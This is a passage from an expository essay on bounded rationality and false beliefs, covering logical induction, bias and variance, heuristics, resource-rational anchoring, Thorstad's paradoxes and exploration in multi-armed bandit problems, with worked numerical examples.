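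Icard (2014), in *Toward Boundedly Rational Analysis*, makes a different objection, that Vul and colleagues compare sampling only with more or less sampling, when some other method might work better than any amount of it. In one of his simulations, agents saw a number of objects and then guessed a hidden feature of a new one. After 30 objects, an agent that just counted how often each feature had occurred was right 65.4% of the time. Agents that kept one, two or five sampled groupings of the objects in mind did worse (62.5% to 64.2%), but those that kept ten did better (66.2%).

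Icard also varied the decisions and the penalty for each sample. Among agents that always took the same number of samples, those that took two or three did best, with an average score of 67.4. An agent that first looked at the penalty and then chose how many samples to take scored 68.5, even after a deduction for the time spent choosing. So always deciding from one sample is not generally the best policy, and much of the error it causes fits the cost reading, since a little more thought on the right decisions would remove it. Acting on a single sample can also help an agent learn, as in Thompson sampling.

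### Uncertainty about mathematics

An agent can be uncertain even when it has all the relevant observations. Take the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is a 7. Arithmetic determines whether this is true, and the laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, so a perfect reasoner would have a credence of either 1 or 0. Nobody can do the calculation, and 0.1 seems the sensible credence. Someone who gives 0.1 to many such claims will be well calibrated and have an average Brier score of about 0.09. A perfect reasoner would score 0, and the difference is due entirely to limited computation.

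*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proposes a standard for credences of this kind. In an imagined market, the agent's credence in a mathematical statement is the price at which anyone may buy or sell a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Each day a theorem prover adds newly proved statements to a list, and the agent updates its prices. If the agent priced every claim of the form "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents, a trader could sell shares in all of them and profit steadily as the digits became known, because only about one digit in ten is a 7. An agent meets the standard if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The paper also describes an algorithm that meets it.

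"Logical Induction" proves that the credences of any agent that meets its standard converge, and that in the limit they obey the laws of probability. The agent's credence approaches 1 for every provable statement and 0 for every refutable one. For statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute, it approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1. The agent can also come to believe theorems before the theorem prover proves them. If an efficient program can list theorems, one for each day, the agent's credence in each day's theorem on that day approaches 1 as the days go by, even if the proofs are much too long to find in time. And if the digits of π have no pattern that an efficient trader could exploit, the agent's credence that a digit too far off to compute yet is a 7 approaches 0.1.

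None of these guarantees specifies a date by which it will hold. If the agent's credences on the first million days were replaced with arbitrary numbers, it would still meet the standard, because a trader can make only a limited profit in a million days. On any particular day the agent may therefore have a credence of 0.99 in a falsehood, or credences in a statement and its negation that don't add up to 1. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, but it shows that a computable reasoner can correct its mathematical credences in the long run.

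An agent with limited computation can still avoid believing mathematical falsehoods outright, as long as it treats as settled only what someone has proved from true axioms.

### Senses that confuse two things

More computing power doesn't help an agent whose observations don't contain the answer. In *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, Roche and Sober discuss a frog that eats flies but sometimes mistakes small metal pellets for them. A frog could avoid this error by believing only "that is a fly or a pellet", but it would then have to treat the two alike. Roche and Sober show that natural selection can favour a frog that tries to tell flies from pellets and is sometimes wrong.

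Suppose 40 flies and 60 pellets pass a frog, which gains 1 point for each fly it eats and loses 2 for each pellet it swallows. A frog that snaps at everything scores 40 − 120 = −80, and one that never snaps scores 0. A frog that misidentifies one object in ten catches 36 flies and swallows 6 pellets, for a score of 36 − 12 = 24. It also has ten false beliefs, four about flies and six about pellets.

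The bolder frog does better because it can draw the distinction, and its mistakes only reduce the gain. A third frog could assign a credence of 36/42, or about 86%, to each fly-like object being a fly. Snapping is worth the risk at that credence, so this frog would snap at the same objects as the bolder frog and also score 24, but without any false beliefs. Roche and Sober's result explains why evolution might leave animals with false beliefs if they can't represent probabilities, but it doesn't show that an agent with imprecise senses must have false beliefs.

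### Bias and variance

Few observations can mislead an agent even when each one is accurate. Statisticians divide the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the difference between the truth and a method's average estimate across many data sets. Variance measures how much those estimates differ from one data set to the next. Noise is the unpredictable part of a new observation, which no method can remove. The course notes *Heuristics and the bias-variance trade-off* use the example of predicting which schools have high dropout rates. Leaving out a factor that matters causes bias, while including an irrelevant one, such as the school colours, causes variance because the colours may happen to correlate with dropout rates in one set of schools but not in the next.

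Suppose a gardener wants to know how much a fertiliser adds to the height of her plants. The true average is 1 cm, and the effect on individual plants has a variance of 4, so it typically differs from the average by about 2 cm. She tries it on two plants.

If she uses the average of the two results, her estimate has no bias and a variance of 4/2 = 2, so its expected squared error is 2. If she ignores her data and believes that the fertiliser has no effect, her estimate is always wrong by 1 cm, so its squared error is 1. Her false belief therefore gives a better estimate than the average does. She would do better still by halving the average. The bias would then be half a centimetre, which adds 0.25 to the expected squared error, and the variance would fall to a quarter of 2, which adds 0.5, for a total of 0.75. If she were predicting the height gained by one further plant, the noise in that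 plant's growth would add 4 to the expected squared error in every case.

The advantage disappears as she collects more data:

| Plants tested | Error of the average | Error of "no effect" | Error of half the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 |

The false belief does well only because the true effect is small. If the fertiliser added 5 cm, believing that it did nothing would give a squared error of 25, compared with 6.75 for half the average of two plants and 2 for the average itself. The gardener can't tell from two plants which case she is in, so she needs some other reason to expect a small effect, such as experience with other fertilisers.

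If she has such a reason, she can use it without believing anything false. Suppose her credences about the effect follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a variance of 2, and the results for individual plants also follow a bell curve. By Bayes' theorem, her best estimate is then half the average of her two plants. This is the method that scored 0.75, and it requires only credences. If she had believed the average outright, that belief would almost certainly have been false too, since the average of two plants is almost never exactly 1 cm.

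### Simple rules that predict better

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that this explains why people can do well with rules of thumb that ignore information. They argue that in some situations a person who used more information would predict less accurately, even if getting the information and thinking it through took no time or effort. They therefore reject the common view that such rules save effort but reduce accuracy.

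The evidence includes 20 studies that compared simple rules with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that estimates how much weight to give each clue. The task was always to say which of two things ranked higher, such as which of two Chicago high schools had more dropouts. One simple rule, called tallying, counts the clues in favour of each option, weighting them equally. Another, take-the-best, goes through the clues from most to least reliable and decides on the first one that distinguishes the options. Take-the-best used 2.4 clues on average, while tallying and regression used 7.7.

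Regression fitted the original data better than the simple rules did, but both rules predicted new data better, and take-the-best was the most accurate. Regression's weights had been fitted to accidents of the particular cases used to estimate them, which statisticians call overfitting. Experienced decision theorists had expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression. Earlier work found that tallying does well when the outcome is hard to predict, when there are at most about ten cases for each clue, and when the clues overlap. With plenty of data and independent clues, the weights are worth estimating.

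These results show that using all the information in one standard way can be worse than ignoring some of it, but not that ignoring it is best. In the gardener's example, "no effect" beat the average of two plants, but an estimate between zero and that average beat both. A regression that moved its weights only part of the way towards equality might also do better than either tallying or ordinary regression.

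A person can also use such a rule without believing anything false. Tallying treats all clues as equally informative, which they almost never are, but someone can count clues while knowing that some are more informative than others, just as the traveller can plan as if the bridge were open.

### False memories about cities

A study of Japanese cities comes closer to showing that false beliefs themselves can help. In *On the adaptive nature of memory-based false belief*, Honda, Matsuka and Ueda (2016) asked 25 students five questions about each of the 100 largest cities in Japan: whether it had a professional baseball team, whether it had a high court, whether it had a bullet train station, whether it was a prefectural capital, and whether it was in the capital area. The students could also answer that they didn't know.

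The larger a city was, the more often students wrongly credited it with a baseball team, a high court or a location in the capital area, although errors about bullet train stations and prefectural capitals showed no clear trend. Students also more often denied real features of smaller cities. They seem to have had a general idea of what big cities are like and used it to fill gaps in their memory.

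Honda and colleagues then simulated people who used these beliefs to judge which city in each of the 4,950 possible pairs had more inhabitants. They compared each student's beliefs with a scrambled version that had the same number of false beliefs and gaps, but in random places. The real beliefs gave more correct answers for 24 of the 25 students when the simulated people used take-the-best, and for 23 or 24 when they used either of two kinds of tallying.

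The simulation shows that false beliefs do less harm when they fit a real pattern than when they are random. It doesn't show that false beliefs are better than true beliefs, because it didn't compare the students with someone who had all the facts right.

Still, in some cases a false belief of this kind leads to the right answer when the truth would lead to the wrong one. Yokohama, the largest city in the study, has about 3.7 million people and no high court. Osaka has 2.7 million people and a high court. A high court is the most reliable of the five clues, so someone who knows the facts and uses take-the-best will wrongly conclude that Osaka is larger. Someone who falsely remembers a high court in Yokohama finds no difference on this clue and goes on to the next. The cities also match on baseball teams, bullet train stations and being prefectural capitals, but only Yokohama is in the capital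 area, which is the last clue, so this person correctly concludes that Yokohama is larger.

The false memory helps here because it carries information about size that the true answer about the court does not. A person who remembered that Yokohama is a very big city could use that fact directly to get the comparison right and still know that the nearest high court is somewhere else.

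## Bounded rationality: can a rational method produce a false belief?

Someone who uses the best method available in the time they have will still get some answers wrong. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about how to judge those answers. Some ask whether the person's evidence supports the belief, and others ask whether the method that led to it was a sensible one to use.

### From judging beliefs to judging methods

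Herbert Simon thought that the method mattered most. In 1976 he wrote that behaviour is "procedurally rational when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". As David Thorstad explains in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022), Simon focused on methods because limits on time and computing power mainly affect them. The shopper who adds up rounded prices saves effort in reaching the total, but believing that the basket comes to £40 takes no less effort than believing that it comes to £40.60.

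Simon's phrase doesn't specify which deliberation is appropriate. Russell and Subramanian gave a precise answer for computer programs in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the best expected results given its information. No real agent can do this in a complicated setting, because working out the best action takes time. A chess program that searches until it finds the right move might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and would lose on the clock. Russell and Subramanian therefore compare whole programs instead of single actions. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine and range of situations if no other program the machine can run would do better on average in those situations. Such a program always exists, because a machine with limited memory can hold only a finite number of programs.

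When every second of thinking costs the same amount, they prove that the best program uses the single procedure with the highest value of

q − c × t,

where q is the expected quality of the resulting action, t is the time the procedure takes, and c is the cost of each unit of time. The statistician I. J. Good had proposed much the same rule in 1971, calling for "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

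Russell and Subramanian's example is a machine that reads addresses and sends each letter to a bin. Suppose a correctly sorted letter earns 1 point, a misdirected one earns nothing, and the designer can choose among three ways of reading an address.

| Method | Time per letter | Letters read correctly | Score if a second costs 0.3 | Score if a second costs 0.1 | Score if a second costs 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
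| Quick | 0.1 seconds | 90% | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Careful | 0.5 seconds | 98% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Thorough | 2 seconds | 99.5% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

When each second used lowers the score by 0.1 points, the designer should choose the careful method, even though it misreads one letter in 50 and the thorough method misreads only one in 200. The extra misreadings are consistent with the view that a rational method can accept some errors to save time, but they don't have to be false beliefs, since the machine can store a probability for each address and reject letters it can't read.

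Resource rationality applies the same rule to people. *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) contrasts it with Simon's view. Simon thought that people reason well until they run out of time or memory, but don't necessarily use either well. Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths, Thomas Icard and others who study resource rationality assume that people use their limited resources almost as well as possible. Icard's reason is that the brain is part of the environment to which an animal's thinking has adapted.

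### Anchoring as adjustment stopped early

In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower, and then estimated how many there were. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates than people who had seen a low one, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people start from an initial number, called the anchor, and adjust it, but usually not enough.

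Lieder (2020) argues that anchoring bias reflects a rational use of limited time. Suppose a person's first guess, the anchor, is 16 units from the truth, and each adjustment halves the remaining distance on average. She loses 1.5 points for each adjustment and 1 point for each unit of final error. She loses the fewest points by making three adjustments (4.5 for time and 2 for error), so she should stop while she is still two units away. If she lost 3 points for each adjustment, she should stop after two, at four units away. In both cases her estimate stays biased towards the anchor because another adjustment would lose her more points for time than it saved in error.

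Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this with an online task about buses. They told people, for example, that Jacob's first bus leaves at 8:01 on average and the next one at 8:21, and showed them ten past departure times. On each trial people saw when Jacob reached the stop and clicked on a timeline to predict when he would depart. A prediction could earn up to 100 points, which the researchers later converted into a small cash bonus. People lost 30 points per second in some rounds and 10 points per unit of error in some. Everyone made 20 predictions under each of the four conditions, with neither penalty, either one, or both. The researchers excluded six of the 30 recruits for misunderstanding the task.

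People seemed to start by guessing that the bus would be about 7.5 minutes late. The table shows how far, on average, they moved from that guess towards the true time.

| | No charge for errors | Charge for errors |
|---|---|---|
| No charge for time | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Charge for time | 19.6% | 42.5% |

As the theory predicts, people adjusted most when errors were penalized and time was not, and least when the reverse was true. Across all four conditions they moved 41.3% of the way, so they would typically predict a delay of about 12.7 minutes for a bus that was 20 minutes late.

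The 41.3% overstates how biased people were. The true times depended partly on chance, so even a perfect forecaster's predictions would have fallen short of them when the bus was very late. But chance played a part in all four conditions, so it can't easily explain the differences between them. In a second experiment, Lieder and colleagues supplied the anchor themselves by first asking whether Jacob would leave before or after a particular time. People predicted an average delay of 12.1 minutes after a late anchor and 10.0 minutes after an early one.

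These results show that people trade accuracy for speed in the right direction, but not that they find the best balance. When people lost points only for time, they would have scored highest by clicking anywhere immediately, yet they still moved a fifth of the way towards the truth. Lieder and colleagues point out that they tested only two levels of each penalty, so people may simply have been switching between a fast way of estimating and a slow one. The responses also may not reflect beliefs, since a person could click on 8:14 to save points without believing that Jacob will leave at 8:14.

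### Thorstad's two paradoxes

If a good method can give a bad result, being rational may seem to sometimes require being irrational. Thorstad calls this the problem of rational irrationality and illustrates it with a search for a hotel room. A woman going to a conference wants a room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets all four conditions. Simon called this satisficing, and it is often sensible because comparing every room would take all evening. But it may lead her to pass up an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely acceptable one for $149. If she saw both rooms side by side, she would probably change her mind.

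Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people conclude that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct prices are 5 cents for the ball and $1.05 for the bat. People seem to read "$1.00 more than the ball" as "$1.00" and subtract that from the total.

Thorstad argues that people may get the bat-and-ball problem wrong while managing their thinking well. Checking every quick answer would waste a lot of time, and checking none would let too many mistakes through. If a person's quick answers to sums are wrong 2% of the time, and a mistake costs her 50 cents, a check that catches every mistake is worth at most 1 cent per sum. If she checks only when it costs her less than that, she will occasionally let a wrong answer through. There is evidence that people notice the risk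 in the bat-and-ball problem, since they take longer over it and feel less sure of their answers than on versions without the trap. When researchers change the numbers, people tend not to make the mistake.

Thorstad's other paradox is a regress. Suppose a man has to decide how much to save for retirement. He could pick a figure at once, or first choose a method for working it out. But choosing a method is also a decision, so he could first think about how to choose methods, and so on without end. Each extra level takes more thought and soon brings little benefit. Some economists have tried to treat the infinite series of decisions as a single problem with a best solution. Thorstad doubts that this describes anything a person with limited time could face, and there may be no such solution.

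Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by leaving the choice of method to a designer, who looks for the best program before the agent has to act. Their standard doesn't require the agent to work out that its program is best. A person has no such designer, although evolution and past experience may have selected some of the methods a person uses.

### What to say about the mistake

Thorstad considers three ways to resolve the paradoxes. They differ over whether the false belief that the ball costs 10 cents is rational.

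One option is to weaken the standard, so that a choice or belief only has to be good enough. By that standard, the woman acted rationally when she booked an acceptable room. The belief about the ball might also be rational, if an error of 5 cents is close enough. Thorstad objects that people who see their mistake in such problems withdraw the answer rather than defend it as satisfactory. A standard of "good enough" would also allow a woman selling her house to turn down a higher price, even if asking for it involved no delay or risk. Nor does it stop the regress, because someone still has to decide what counts as good enough.

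Simon judged a result by the method that produced it. If satisficing was a rational way to choose a hotel, the resulting booking is rational, and if the person managed her thinking well, so is her belief that the ball costs 10 cents. Thorstad replies that this leaves no way to describe what went wrong. The person used an unsuitable shortcut and reached a conclusion that contradicts the information in the question, and we need to be able to say so even if she had good reason not to check.

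Thorstad himself proposes assessing each level separately. The booking is irrational if a better room was available, because the time spent searching doesn't make the chosen room better. Satisficing may still have been the most rational way to search, because time counts at that level. In the bat-and-ball problem, the decision not to check may be rational while the shortcut and the belief are irrational. The regress is no longer a problem either, because the man saving for retirement doesn't have to solve every level at once. He probably faces only the first few, and doing nothing may be the rational response to any higher ones.

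Whether we blame someone can depend on whether we judge their decision or how they made it. Thorstad describes a mother who is so busy finding money for food and electricity that she gives too little thought to a loan, can't repay it, and loses her home. He thinks she was wrong to take the loan but divided her attention as well as she could. Someone who believes society should help only people who aren't responsible for their misfortune would reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they judged her choice to take the loan or how she divided her attention. Thorstad thinks that how she made the decision should count at least as much as the decision itself.

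Thorstad's view seems the most accurate of the three, but it needs a distinction between false beliefs and irrational ones. The woman who trusts a falsified mileage has a false belief that her evidence supports, so neither her belief nor her method is irrational. The person who gets the price of the ball wrong has all the evidence she needs, and her belief contradicts it. So a rational method can produce a false belief by following misleading evidence or by taking a shortcut that leaves out good evidence. Neither case shows that the belief was unavoidable. The person pricing the ball could have answered "probably 10 cents", and if she already felt unsure, that may be all she believed.

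### More accurate but less consistent

A better method can also make an agent's judgements contradict one another. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, a summary of his work on this trade-off, Thorstad gives the example of a woman choosing between three cars.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating (stars) | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

A very simple rule is to buy the cheapest car and consider safety only if the prices are equal. With this rule she always chooses Car C, even if the other cars cost only a dollar more. A more sensible rule is to ignore price differences under $1,000 and choose the safer car. With this rule she prefers A to B, because the prices are close and A is safer, and she prefers B to C for the same reason. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, which is too much to ignore, so she also prefers C to A, and her preferences are circular.

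If she forms a belief in each comparison about which car is the better buy, at least one of the three beliefs must be false. But consistent beliefs can be less accurate. Suppose A is the best buy and C the worst. The sensible rule then gives her two true beliefs and one false one, while the simple rule gives her three consistent beliefs, all of them false. The bolder detective with three suspects was in a similar position.

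She could avoid the circle by giving every feature a dollar value. If a star is worth $600 to her, A ranks above B and B above C, with no contradiction. The conflict between accuracy and consistency therefore comes from using a rule that takes little effort to apply, and Thorstad accepts that his arguments depend on limits to how much an agent can compute. Weighing everything is easy with three cars and two features, but harder with hundreds of options. Checking a large set of beliefs for contradictions can also be impossible in practice. *Toward A Cognitive Science Of Beliefs*, by Sommer, Musolino and Hemmer, reports a calculation by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak. He found that using a truth table to check 138 logically independent statements for consistency would take 20 billion years, even if each line took only as long as light needs to cross a proton.

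Thorstad gives two general reasons why accuracy and consistency conflict. An agent with many methods can pick one that suits each problem, but it may then use different methods on similar problems and get conflicting answers. Complicated methods can also be more accurate than simple ones, but they create new ways to be inconsistent, such as giving different answers when the same question is worded differently. He returned to complexity in a later paper, *The Complexity-Coherence Tradeoff in Cognition*, which Arvan (2025) listed as forthcoming in *Mind*.

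Thorstad uses complexity to explain why humans, the most sophisticated animals, are also the least consistent. He says that inconsistency in a rat is a noteworthy scientific finding, while researchers have found people breaking nearly every rule of logic and probability. This may be partly because people have more opinions to test. An experimenter can ask a person the same question in two wordings, which is impossible with a rat.

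### Does the theory excuse every error?

The main objection to resource rationality is that nobody knows how much effort thinking takes. If researchers can choose the amount after they have seen an error, they can make almost any error look like the best use of limited resources. They can say that a student who gets the bat-and-ball problem wrong in two seconds was saving time, and that one who gets it wrong after ten minutes would have needed even more effort to use the right method.

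The psychologist John Anderson saw this danger in 1990, when he proposed explaining human thought as the best response to people's goals and surroundings. He worried that theorists could fit any behavior by assuming hidden mental limits, so he allowed only limits that every real agent must have. For example, he could rule out a calculation that needs more time and space than the universe contains. Critics such as Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis still compared this kind of research to just-so stories.

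Fleig-Goldstein replies that assuming people are optimal is a way to discover their real limits. He compares it to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Uranus had strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, and astronomers who trusted the theory inferred that an unknown planet was pulling on it. In psychology, researchers work out what an ideal reasoner would do, look for ways people systematically differ from it, and ask what limit would produce those differences. They then add that limit to the model and look for what is still unexplained. Errors are especially informative about how people reason because many methods lead to the same right answer. Similarly, two students who give the same wrong answer in an exam are more likely to have cheated than two who give the same right one.

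Icard's main example is how people sort things into categories, such as insects that sting and insects that don't. An ideal reasoner would consider every possible way of grouping the insects seen so far. Adam Sanborn and colleagues found that people differ from this ideal in two regular ways. The order in which they see the examples affects their answers, and if a grouping has a 10% chance of being right, about 10% of people choose it. A program that stores only one randomly chosen grouping shows both patterns. In Icard's simulations, storing more groupings gave slightly better results. He reasoned that if people are making the best use of their resources, the effort of keeping a second grouping in mind must outweigh about 1–2% of the benefit of being right instead of wrong.

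This inference assumes what the critics doubt. As a safeguard, Fleig-Goldstein requires that a cost inferred from one error also improve predictions about other tasks, and he says researchers have not yet shown this for categorisation. The history of astronomy shows why the safeguard matters. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, and nineteenth-century astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain it. Vulcan does not exist, and the deviation turned out to be evidence against Newton's theory.

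The bus experiment is less open to the objection, because the researchers set the charges for time and error in advance. If people had ignored the charges, the theory would have failed. But almost any theory in which people respond to incentives predicts that they take more care when mistakes are expensive, so the result only modestly supports the stronger claim that people are close to optimal.

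Another safeguard is to compare what people did with what they could have done. Sommer and colleagues argue that a standard of rationality is worthless unless people can both meet it and fail it. Some people answer the usual tests of reasoning correctly, which shows that the right answers are within human reach, although those people may know something that the others don't.

### False premises

Sommer and colleagues add that a false belief may come from a person's existing beliefs, with no fault in their reasoning. Someone who believes that water contains arsenic and that arsenic is poisonous can validly conclude that water is poisonous. They also describe two people who reason in the same way, but one has received accurate news and the other propaganda. Each looks for arguments that support their own view, which makes sense if they have good reason to be confident in it. An observer might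 say that one was exposing fake news and the other was making excuses.

Two good reasoners can see the same evidence and still hold very different credences. Suppose a report is four times as likely to appear if a dam is unsafe as if it is safe. By Bayes' theorem, a person who had a credence of 0.5 that the dam is safe should lower it to 0.2. Someone whose trusted friends had convinced her that the dam was safe, giving her a credence of 0.95, should lower it only to about 0.83. If the dam is unsafe, her credence is still very inaccurate, and an experimenter who didn't know about her friends might conclude that she was ignoring the evidence.

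Limited memory can leave people with false premises too. Suppose a woman hears that a footbridge has closed, works out that the main road is now the quickest way to work, and remembers the conclusion but not the reason. When she later hears that the bridge has reopened, she may go on believing that the main road is quickest. Sommer and colleagues explain that storing conclusions saves working them out again, but they can outlast the premises that supported them. An agent that kept a record of its reasons could avoid this error, but it would need more memory and more checking whenever something changed.

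Sommer and colleagues don't estimate how many false beliefs arise from false premises, but they cite research which found that political opponents often disagree about basic facts, and that these differences explain much of what looks like biased reasoning. Behaviour alone often can't show whether the premises or the reasoning is at fault, because sound reasoning from false premises can look just like bad reasoning from true ones. The false premises may also have come from poor reasoning themselves. Where the premises are to blame, giving people better information should help more than teaching them to reason differently.

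## How learning algorithms explore, and the false estimates this involves

Agents often have to collect better information themselves, and what they try depends on what they already believe. A diner who thinks a restaurant is bad won't go back, so if she is wrong, she won't find out.

Statisticians study this problem by imagining a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits. In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees what that option pays, but not what the others would have paid. The agent tries to maximize its total payout. Trying an option it is unsure about may reduce its payout now but help it choose better later. Herbert Robbins gave the problem its mathematical form in the early 1950s.

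### How an agent drops the better option

Suppose option A always gives 0.5 points, and the agent knows this. Option B gives 1 point with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, so it averages 0.1 points more per round, but the agent doesn't know that. The agent starts with B, keeps choosing it until B's average reward so far falls below 0.5, and then switches to A permanently.

The switch comes as soon as B has failed once more than it has paid. Let x be the probability that this ever happens. It happens on the first trial with probability 0.4. Otherwise B is one success ahead, and the failures have to catch up and then get one ahead, which has probability x × x. So

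x = 0.4 + 0.6x².

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. The smaller one is correct, because B pays more often than it fails and its successes may stay ahead of its failures forever. The agent therefore drops the better option two times out of three. In most of these cases it does so after a single failure, with an estimate of 0 for an option worth 0.6. It never corrects this estimate, because it never tries B again. If B had instead paid on the first three rounds, the agent would have overestimated it at 1, but it would have kept choosing B and the average would have drifted down towards 0.6.

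Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. They argued that it offers another explanation for behaviour that people usually attribute to a dislike of risk or change. For example, a manager who never uses new suppliers may have stopped trying them after one bad delivery.

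Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even when a learner chooses an option less often after a poor start, rather than giving it up completely. Suppose two people each try an option five times, and it pays half the time on average. One sees four successes and takes 45 more trials, while the other sees one success and takes only five more. If half of the later trials pay, the first person's estimate falls from 80% to 53%, but the second's rises only from 20% to 35%. Denrell also shows that most Bayesian learners underestimate an option's expected value, although their estimates can be right on average if a few large overestimates balance many small underestimates.

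### When a careful seller stops learning

An agent that uses Bayes' theorem correctly can still fail to escape the trap. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller who updates her credences correctly but always charges the price that looks most profitable for the next customer. In one example, the chance of a sale at a price of p dollars is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, and the seller doesn't know which. The best price is about $0.78 in the first case and $1.33 in the second.

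If her credence in the second case is 2/3, the price that looks best is $1. But at $1 both formulas give a 50% chance of a sale, so neither a sale nor a refusal changes her credence, and she keeps charging $1 forever. She earns 50 cents per customer on average, while the best price would earn 53 or 54 cents, depending on which formula is true. She has no false belief, but her credence will never become more accurate.

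If she charged $1.10 instead, her expected earnings would fall by only about half a cent per customer, and she would start to learn. Harrison and colleagues prove that a seller who avoids uninformative prices finds the truth exponentially fast. They also describe two modified versions of the short-sighted policy. With either one, the seller's total expected loss, compared with a seller who knew the right formula from the start, stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive.

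Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn the truth, if she gives future profits less weight than present ones. At some point, what she could still learn is worth less to her than the sales she would lose by experimenting.

### Optimistic starting values

One remedy is to give the agent a high initial estimate of every option it hasn't tried. Suppose its record for B starts with five imaginary successes. The agent now switches to A only if real failures outnumber real successes by six. The probability that failures ever increase their lead by one is 2/3, so the agent drops B, the better option, with probability (2/3)⁶, or about 9%.

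The optimism loses more points if B is the worse option. Suppose B succeeds with probability 0.4. Failures then outnumber successes by an average of 0.2 per trial, so it takes an average of five trials for failures to get one ahead and 30 for them to get six ahead. Each trial of B yields 0.1 points less on average than a trial of A.

| Imaginary successes | Chance of dropping B if it pays with probability 0.6 | Expected trials of B if it pays with probability 0.4 | Points lost on those trials |
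|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 44% | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 9% | 30 | 3 |
| 10 | 1% | 55 | 5.5 |

With five imaginary successes, the agent loses about 58 fewer points on average over 1,000 rounds if B is better, and 2.5 more if B is worse. The imaginary successes are therefore worth having if there is more than about a 4% chance that B is better. This assumes that the only harm from a bad trial is the points it fails to earn.

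Whether the agent has a false belief depends on how it uses the record. If it treats the five added successes as real, it believes something false, and after one real failure it would expect B to pay five times out of six. But it could use the padded record only to choose between A and B, and use the real trials for everything else, such as forecasting its income. Like the traveller who plans as if the bridge were open, it would then avoid the false belief and lose almost nothing. Even an agent with only the padded record would correct most of the error over time. After 100 real trials with 60 successes, its estimate would be 65/105, or about 62%.

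### Upper confidence bounds

The influence of an optimistic starting value fades as real trials accumulate, so a long run of bad luck can still make the agent drop a good option for good. A method based on upper confidence bounds avoids this by giving every option a bonus that depends on how little the agent has tried it. In a standard version that Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002, for payments between 0 and 1, the agent chooses the option with the highest value of

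average payment + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried that option, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose that after 100 rounds the agent has tried one option 90 times, with an average of 0.6, and another 10 times, with an average of 0.4. The first option scores 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92 and the second scores 0.4 + 0.96 = 1.36, so the agent chooses the second. If the second option's average stays at 0.4, the agent returns to the first after about 25 more trials. It never permanently abandons the second option, because ln t keeps growing while that option's n stays the same, so its score eventually becomes the higher one again.

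The score of 1.36 is an upper limit that the second option's true average is very unlikely to exceed, and the agent can believe this without believing anything false. The score can't be a belief about what the option pays, since no payment exceeds 1. Computer scientists call the approach "optimism in the face of uncertainty", but the optimism is in the rule the agent uses to choose. Its estimate of the second option is still 0.4, the average of what it has seen.

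### Thompson sampling

Another way out of the trap is to choose an option at random in, say, one round out of 20. This needs no optimism, but in those rounds the agent keeps trying clearly bad options as often as promising ones. In 1933 William Thompson proposed a method that explores mainly among options that might still be best. The agent keeps a posterior distribution for each option's rate of payment, draws one value at random from each distribution, and chooses the option with the highest draw.

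Suppose the agent begins by treating every possible success rate for B as equally likely, and B fails on its first trial. A draw for B then has a 1/4 chance of being above A's 0.5, so the agent will probably try B again within a few rounds. After a second failure the chance falls to 1/8, and after a third to 1/16. If B has succeeded in 40 of 100 trials, the chance is only about 2%. The probability that the agent chooses B always equals its credence that B is better.

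When the draw for B is 0.7, the agent acts for that round as if B paid 70% of the time. The draw only determines the choice, and the agent updates the posterior on real payments alone. If it believed its draws, it would change its mind without new evidence when the next draw was 0.3.

A person who can keep only one hypothesis in mind does not store a posterior distribution over hypotheses. Vul and colleagues discussed an experiment in which people learned a single category rule and applied it to every test object, possibly because they had this limit. Someone with this limit might explore by believing one hypothesis for a time and then another, and some of those beliefs would be false. These false beliefs would come from limited memory, since an agent that stores the whole distribution explores in the same way without them.

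### Exploring because information is valuable

An ideal planner can explore without optimism or randomness. It works out how each trial might change its later choices, and counts any expected improvement as part of the trial's value.

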